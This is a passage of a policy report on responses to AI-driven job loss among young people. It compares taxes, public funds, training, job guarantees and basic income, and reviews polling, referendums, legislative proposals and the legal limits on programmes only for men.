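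The drop that The Fiscal Times reports implies that the corporate tax raises roughly $360 billion a year. Funding guaranteed jobs for young people through this tax would require it to raise about 40% more. Funding $1,000 a month for every adult would require additional revenue equal to nine times what the tax raises now, which no plausible rate could achieve.

**Taxes on computing.** A government could instead tax each hour of chip use or each unit of electricity that a data centre consumes. Data centres are large and hard to hide, and in Restrepo's model nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing. But the tax would also make medical research and other valuable uses of computing more expensive, and companies could build data centres elsewhere. It would raise less money as chips and software became more efficient, unless the government kept increasing the rate.

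The best argument for taxing AI use is that taxes on wages already encourage employers to use machines instead of workers. Suppose a worker costs an employer $30 an hour, including $7 in tax, and AI does the same work for $27. The employer saves $3 an hour by switching, but the government loses $7. A tax of more than $3 an hour on the AI would prevent the switch. Cutting the tax on the worker by the same amount would also prevent it, and would be simpler.

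A tax aimed only at AI that replaces people would be very hard to administer. The same software might do a clerk's whole job but only help a nurse write notes. And when a firm stops hiring beginners, there is no dismissal to tax.

A public fund could buy shares in AI companies, or receive new shares from them as a tax, and pay for benefits out of the returns, as Alaska does with its oil money. The fund would grow fastest if AI became very profitable, which is when workers might most need the money. The fund also wouldn't make AI more expensive to use.

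The main problem is how large a fund would have to be. At a payout of 4% a year, a fund would need $81 trillion, or about 2.7 times American GDP, to pay every adult $1,000 a month. To guarantee jobs for young people, it would need about $4 trillion. If the government owned a 10% stake in companies worth a combined $10 trillion, the same payout rate would provide $40 billion a year, which is about $148 per adult or a quarter of the annual cost of the job guarantee.

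The government would have to raise taxes or borrow more to buy the shares, and taking them from companies would reduce what private investors expect to earn. Owning shares would also give the government a financial reason to regulate those companies less strictly. With a fund that held the whole stock market, the government would have a smaller stake in particular AI companies and wouldn't have to guess which of them will succeed.

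### Mild and severe displacement

Which response is the best value depends on how many people lose work. The table compares a loss of 1% of American jobs with a loss of 30%, and counts only the people displaced.

| | 1.6 million displaced | 49 million displaced |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a month for every adult | $3.24 trillion | $3.24 trillion |
| $1,000 a month for displaced people only | $20 billion | $589 billion |
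| Guaranteed jobs for all of them | $59 billion | $1.78 trillion |
| Training for a fifth, at $23,100 each | $8 billion | $227 billion |

If displacement is mild, good training ranks first for people who can get in, because other jobs still exist and the extra earnings can repay the cost. A job guarantee ranks second, for people who are turned down for training. Universal basic income ranks last, because paying everyone would cost about $2 million a year for each displaced person.

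If displacement is severe, cash ranks first of the three responses because it would discourage few people from taking jobs they could have had. Training ranks last because it loses its value as jobs disappear. If Year Up's gains were spread evenly and stopped after two years instead of five, its marginal value of public funds (MVPF) would fall from 2.0 to about 0.6. A cheap course like the one at Per Scholas would still be worthwhile if its gains lasted only two years, but not if nobody was hiring when the course ended.

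Guaranteed jobs would probably still rank second. They provide company and routine, but they cost three times as much per person as the cash payment, and somebody would have to organise work for 49 million people. The Levy plan is meant to shrink when private employers start hiring again, but after severe displacement they might not, and the scheme would become permanent.

Even with 49 million people displaced, paying only them would take less than a fifth of the gross cost of paying everyone. The case for a universal payment therefore depends on how hard it is to identify who has been displaced. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends strengthening unemployment insurance instead of building new programmes, because nobody knows how large the disruption will be or whom it will hit. Unemployment insurance expands automatically when people are laid off,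 so it is a sensible first response to mild displacement. But as one reader replied, a student who never got a first job would receive nothing, and most of the young people who have lost out to AI so far are in a similar position.

A payment to every young adult who is neither working nor studying would not require a work history. Paying all 8.8 million of them would cost about $105 billion a year, less than guaranteeing jobs for half of them. However, it would reward people for leaving a job or a course, so the number of claimants could grow.

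## Polls, referendums and bills

In some polls, most Americans support all three responses to AI job loss. But governments pass training programmes much more often than job guarantees, and no country pays everyone a basic income large enough to live on. This is partly because support for cash drops sharply when people can choose jobs instead.

### Jobs or cash

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) includes a March survey of 6,594 Americans. The firm, which tests political messages for Democrats, asked what the government should prioritise to protect people from job losses caused by AI. The columns on the right divide people by how they voted in 2024.

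| | All | Harris voters | Swing voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating good-paying jobs | 54% | 57% | 53% | 51% |
| Giving people money directly | 17% | 21% | 15% | 13% |
| Neither | 15% | 8% | 17% | 22% |
| Not sure | 14% | 13% | 15% | 15% |

More than half of both parties' voters chose jobs. The wording was only that the government should "ensure there are new jobs available", so some voters may have been thinking of private-sector jobs rather than a legal guarantee.

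Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes another Blue Rose survey, which asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Respondents still preferred a job guarantee to a universal basic income. People who had voted for both Biden and Harris leaned more towards the basic income, and middle-aged people were more evenly split than the young or the old.

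More in Common's *An Unexpected Solution to AI Economic Uncertainty* reports an even wider gap. Seven times as many Americans preferred to earn financial support and training through national service as preferred direct payments. However, More in Common ran the poll with American Service Project, which campaigns for national service, and only the service option included training.

Cash payments get more support when people can approve of several policies at once. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked about programmes funded by a tax on AI companies. Job training and job creation each had 74% support, expanded unemployment insurance 70% and universal basic income 59%. This is consistent with the Blue Rose result, because a voter can like a monthly payment and still want the government to create jobs first. When money is limited, the Blue Rose ranking is probably a better guide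 to what will pass.

### How wording changes support

Public support for a job guarantee depends on who would pay for it. Verasight's *A jobs guarantee funded by high-income taxes has broad support* (2026) found that 65% of 1,000 American adults supported a federal job guarantee funded by an extra 5% income tax on people earning over $200,000. In a parallel version of the survey, 75% supported a guarantee offering the same jobs but funded by a tax on incomes over $1 million.

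Calling a payment a dividend may also increase support for it. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), another 1,000 adults ticked every policy they wanted from a list of seven. The most popular was a dividend to all Americans from taxes on AI companies and data centres (39.9%), followed by free retraining (37.3%) and easier access to unemployment benefits (36.3%), though sampling error could easily have changed the order. The retraining option was about learning to use AI safely, not moving to another occupation.

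Poll questions about basic income can emphasize people's needs or the possibility that they won't work. The Pew Research Center's 2020 question, reproduced in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), described a federal payment of roughly $1,000 a month to every adult citizen, "whether or not they work". Pew's *More Americans oppose than favor the government providing a universal basic income* reports that young people supported the payment by about two to one, although the public as a whole opposed it. One of the questions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) instead described enough money for "a basic level of shelter, healthcare and food". The researchers in that study averaged answers to three differently worded questions, which is sensible because no single wording is neutral.

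In an older Gallup and Northeastern University poll, respondents were closely divided on a basic income limited to people who lost their jobs to AI, with 48% in support and 52% opposed. According to SciPol's *Gallup poll*, support was 65% among Democrats and 28% among Republicans.

The hardest test of public support comes from *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), by the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, a policy group that works with Blue Rose. People read short arguments for and against each of 79 economic policies, then had to take a side. Supporters still outnumbered opponents for 61 of the policies, and labour market and training policies did best. But reading a sentence of criticism is a milder test than a campaign in which opponents spend months talking about taxes.

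People's views on policy may also differ from what they would do themselves. *What is Work For?* (2026) asked workers how much guaranteed income they would need to leave their jobs. Most said they would leave if it fully replaced their pay, while 20% would stay even if it came to 120% of their pay. People who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would leave for slightly less. So many of those who tell pollsters that the government should provide jobs would apparently leave their own for a large enough guaranteed income.

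### What young men think

Young men worry less about AI than young women, which fits their lower exposure to it. In the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), 40% of young men and 48% of young women expected AI to take away more opportunities than it created. JUST Capital's *Does Gen Z Feel Ready To Thrive In an AI-Powered Economy?* found that 56% of young men and 45% of young women were not concerned about AI cutting entry-level jobs in their field.

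But concern among young people is growing. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans aged 18 to 29 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. A month earlier, CBS News (2026) found that only 57% of under-30s expected fewer jobs, but its question didn't specify a period.

Pollsters rarely publish young men's views on basic income, job guarantees or retraining separately from young women's. The closest result comes from a survey publicised by Paid Leave for All, a campaign group, in which 64% of Gen Z men, compared with 52% of all men, said the government had not done enough to ensure that men could support themselves and their families. This suggests that young men want help, but it does not show which kind they would prefer.

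Results for young people of both sexes are mixed. In open-ended answers to Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce*, calls for a basic income came mostly from younger voters and Democrats. But Ramamurti reports that younger Americans prefer a job guarantee. National service has 65% support among Gen Z, who would do the serving, and more among older generations. More in Common also found that Americans opposed national service when the question described it as mandatory.

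In Britain, young people's views on retraining are close to those of the public as a whole. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) asked whether the government should guarantee retraining and support for workers displaced by AI, or whether individuals should be mainly responsible for keeping their skills up to date. Among people aged 16 to 29, 51% chose the government guarantee and 29% chose individual responsibility, compared with 53% and 27% of the public.

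### Votes and bans

Basic income has done much worse in referendums than in most polls. In June 2016, 76.9% of Swiss voters rejected a constitutional amendment to introduce an unconditional basic income. Supporters had argued that automation would destroy jobs, and some marched through Zurich dressed as robots. Supporters suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult, but the amendment left the amount and the funding to parliament, so opponents could warn of almost any tax rise.

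In October 2025, Hamburg voted on a far smaller proposal, a three-year basic income trial for about 2,000 residents, and still rejected it by 62.6% to 37.4%. The city's voters approved a stricter climate target on the same day, so they were not simply hostile to ambitious or expensive ideas.

By the end of 2024, the American states of Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota had banned local governments from running guaranteed-income schemes. The Texas Supreme Court blocked Harris County's plan to pay about 1,900 poor households $500 a month. These decisions don't prevent a federal payment, but they make it harder to gather evidence in conservative states, where voters would need the most convincing.

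Alaska shows that conservative voters can become attached to a universal payment once they receive it. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed letting the state spend part of its oil fund's earnings on government services, which many feared would shrink their dividends. Winning a vote for a new payment funded by taxes is much harder than defending an existing one funded by investments.

### What company leaders propose

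The people building AI tend to favour sharing its profits. Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed an annual tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies and private land, and distributing the proceeds to every adult. He has since suggested giving people a share of computing power instead of money. Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income" in a world where work is optional, though this is more a prediction than a policy proposal.

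Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, although King's College London notes that he has since suggested jobs will change and adapt. He also floated a tax of about 3% on the revenue AI companies earn from use of their models. To fund the $159 billion job guarantee for young people costed earlier, the tax would need $5.3 trillion of taxable revenue a year. To pay every American adult $1,000 a month, it would need $108 trillion, more than three times US GDP. Of the three responses, only training could plausibly be funded soon by a tax of this size.

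*More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half* (Cawley, 2026) reports growing support among American employees for moving half of AI companies' stock into a public wealth fund. Under the assumptions used earlier for a 10% stake, this would pay each adult about $740 a year, which would be welcome but wouldn't replace a wage.

### What governments and unions propose

The Trump administration favours training and opposes a basic income. Its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called for rapid retraining and better research on AI's effects on work. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, dismissed as a left-wing fantasy the idea that people would live on government payments instead of working. The 2025 tax law also extended Pell Grants, federal grants for low-income students, to job-training courses of 8 to 14 weeks from July 2026. A course can qualify only if at least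 70% of its students finish and at least 70% find work.

The America First Policy Institute argues that there is no displacement for policy to address, because AI has not reduced total employment or wages. As evidence, it cites data centre construction and a study of 21,000 American firms in which entry-level employment rose by 12% at the heaviest users of AI. But it concedes that the study doesn't prove AI caused the rise, since firms that were already growing may have been more willing to buy AI. It recommends better government data, and suggests that Congress consider requiring firms with more than 500 employees to report AI's effects on jobs and pay.

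Politicians in both parties support measuring the problem. In November 2025 senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI and jobs left unfilled because of it. Counting unfilled jobs matters for young men who never get a first job. The America First Policy Institute cites a March 2026 letter in which nine senators from both parties complained that official data on AI and work lagged far behind private data.

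Democrats have proposed more direct help. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, supports taxing AI companies to pay for a jobs programme, according to The New Republic. Bonnie Watson Coleman's guaranteed-income bill would pay 10,000 people roughly the rent of a two-bedroom home for three years. Cory Booker's 2018 bill would have tested a job guarantee in up to 15 areas of high unemployment. Both bills would start with pilots, and neither became law.

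Blue Rose has tested a bolder message for Democrats, which promises that anyone who loses a job to AI will get a new one and keep an income of up to $250,000. The promise is designed for people who already have jobs, so it would not cover a 22-year-old who has never been hired.

The British government's Youth Guarantee offers training, work experience and subsidised jobs. The government also offers free AI courses, which it hopes will reach 10 million workers by 2030. In January 2026 the investment minister, Jason Stockwood, said that some form of basic income might be needed for people whose jobs disappeared, but this is not government policy.

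Trade unions have mostly asked for more power at work. The AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, wants stronger bargaining rights and limits on how employers use AI. Its British counterpart, the TUC, wants workers to have a say in how firms introduce AI and a share of the gains. Such rules could slow displacement, but they mainly protect people who already have jobs. If the rules made dismissals harder without protecting entry-level posts, employers might cut costs by hiring fewer beginners.

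### National service and unemployment insurance

National service would give a young man a temporary job with training and a sense of purpose. More in Common defined it as a voluntary period of mostly civilian work in areas such as skilled trades, health care and disaster response. More than eight in ten Democrats and Republicans supported it. Voices for National Service's *Powering Workforce Resilience in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that people usually learn skills by doing junior tasks, that AI has broken this route, and that AmeriCorps, the main federal service programme, could replace it.

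Carnegie Corporation of New York reports an estimate of about 65,000 full-time service years annually, enough for fewer than one in 100 of the 8.8 million Americans aged 18 to 29 who are neither working nor studying. Federal cuts recently threatened at least 30,000 service positions. Despite support in polls, Congress has paid for few places, perhaps because that support, as More in Common acknowledges, has tended to be broad but not intense.

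Unemployment insurance, by contrast, already operates in every state, but it excludes people who have never worked. The Argument points out that it struggled during the pandemic and needs repair before another shock. The proposal in Verasight's June survey would extend it to young workers who can't find a job by removing the requirements for past earnings and work experience. Thirty-six percent of adults chose this option, almost as many as chose retraining, which suggests that covering first-time jobseekers is politically possible.

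Another rival proposal is wage insurance, which pays a displaced worker part of the difference if his new job pays less than his old one. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) cites estimates that an American version raised the chance of employment by 8% to 17% and largely paid for itself. Wage insurance could help a lorry driver who takes a lower-paid warehouse job, but not someone looking for his first job.

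AI Frontiers recommends wage insurance, retraining and temporary public jobs first, then public ownership of AI and universal services if machines take over most work. This order makes sense because the value of each response changes as jobs disappear. But public funds take decades to grow, so a government that waited for mass unemployment would start one too late.

### Why retraining gets enacted

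Cost is the simplest reason. A government can expand training gradually, say from 5,000 places this year to 10,000 next year, but a basic income paid to only some people is no longer universal. Britons have also become more doubtful that the country could afford one. According to YouGov (2024), 35% thought in May 2022 that it could and 45% thought it couldn't, and opinion had since swung towards "unaffordable" by more than ten points.

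Beliefs about who deserves help also affect support for these policies. In British government polling published as the *Young people and work report*, 93% said it was important for the government to act on the number of young people outside work and education. Asked why the number had risen, 41% blamed a lack of motivation and 37% a lack of apprenticeships and entry-level jobs. Training can satisfy both groups because, unlike an unconditional payment, it requires effort and offers a route into work.

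AI may not make voters more generous. *Automation versus openness* reports experiments in Spain in which people did not consider workers who had lost their jobs to automation more deserving of support than those who had lost them to globalisation. Diessner, Hope and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,916 Americans and found them less willing to give welfare to people with a university education. Graduates hold many of the jobs most exposed to AI, so the young men for whom the evidence of displacement is strongest may receive the least sympathy.

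Retraining also has colleges, job centres and employers ready to deliver it, and they will lobby to keep the money. For a job guarantee, governments would have to build much of the organisation from scratch. Administration is a weaker objection to cash than The Argument suggests, though, because the US tax authority sent pandemic payments to most households within weeks. It had more trouble reaching people who don't file tax returns, a group that would include many jobless young men.

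Training produces results that politicians can point to, such as certificates and graduates in new jobs. If a trainee doesn't find work, people may blame him instead of the programme. Critics of cash payments can easily point to a recipient who stops working, while the benefits are often private.

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), however, concludes that the main federal training system has largely failed to make workers more resilient to automation, partly because very few participants receive formal retraining. Voters may also disagree about what retraining means. Magistro, a survey researcher, told Northeastern Global News that it could mean teaching people to use AI or preparing them for jobs less exposed to it. This vagueness probably helps bills pass, because legislators can support the same bill with different kinds of training in mind.

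### Could a programme be only for young men?

In the United States, a government programme that excluded women would probably be unlawful. The Supreme Court requires an "exceedingly persuasive" justification when a government treats the sexes differently, a standard it applied in 1996 when it ordered a state military college to admit women. The rule also protects men. In 1982 the Court made a women's nursing school in Mississippi admit a male student. Federal employment and job-training laws also ban sex discrimination in training.

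The US Supreme Court has sometimes allowed governments to favour one sex to make up for past discrimination. In 1977 it upheld a Social Security rule that gave women slightly higher pensions to compensate for employers having underpaid them. It would be hard to defend a programme for young men on these grounds, because men's recent job losses came mostly from trade, technology and the business cycle.

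British law is a little more flexible. The Equality Act 2010 allows proportionate "positive action" for a group that is disadvantaged, has particular needs or is under-represented in an activity. Advertising nursing courses to men would probably qualify, but closing the Jobs Guarantee to women almost certainly wouldn't, because young women are slightly more likely than young men to be neither working nor in education.

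The best argument for a separate programme is that young men seem to respond differently to losing work. When Chinese imports destroyed factory jobs, young women went into education, but young men mostly didn't. Young men without jobs also spend far more time alone. Some might join a men's group but not a mixed course, although none of the trials described earlier tested this.

One argument against a men-only programme is that young women are more exposed to AI, and a woman who can't find a first job needs help just as much. Such a programme could also suggest that men have a stronger claim to work, which few Americans believe. In The Argument's *The bros are more liberal than you think*, about 18% of men and the same share of women agreed that women are taking jobs that should go to men. A programme can also help men without excluding women. The Career Academies were open to both sexes but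 clearly raised only men's earnings.

A government could instead recruit men for programmes open to everyone. Since 1992, the United States has given grants to organisations that help women into apprenticeships in male-dominated trades. Similar grants could help men enter health care and teaching by funding male mentors and trial placements.

Neutral entry rules can also reach many men, depending on which one is chosen. The table uses figures from British statistics and the job and training programmes described earlier.

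| Who is included | Share who are men |
|---|---|
| Everyone aged 16–24 outside work and education, Britain | 50% |
| Only those looking for work | 61% |
| Only those not looking for work | 44% |
| Future Jobs Fund participants aged 20–24 | 73% |
| Trainees for transport and manufacturing, Tulsa | 84% |
| Trainees for information technology, New York | 87% |

Rules based on occupation could reach the highest share of men. If driverless lorries spread, for example, a programme for displaced drivers would serve mostly men without mentioning sex. Rules based on place would work well if job losses were concentrated in factory or warehouse towns, but less well for losses of office jobs, which are more spread out.

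American courts generally accept gender-neutral rules that happen to favour men. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for public jobs, although more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. But the Court said it would have ruled differently if legislators had chosen the rule because it would disadvantage women. A bill to help displaced drivers should therefore be safe if its sponsors want to help drivers, but it would be more vulnerable if they said publicly that they chose drivers to exclude women.

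The most isolated young men are the hardest to reach with a gender-neutral rule. Many have stopped looking for work, so a scheme for jobseekers would miss them. Opening it to everyone not in work or education would include them, but about 56% of the people added would be women, many of them looking after children. The scheme would then need to pay for childcare as well as for staff who could find young men at home and persuade them to take part.
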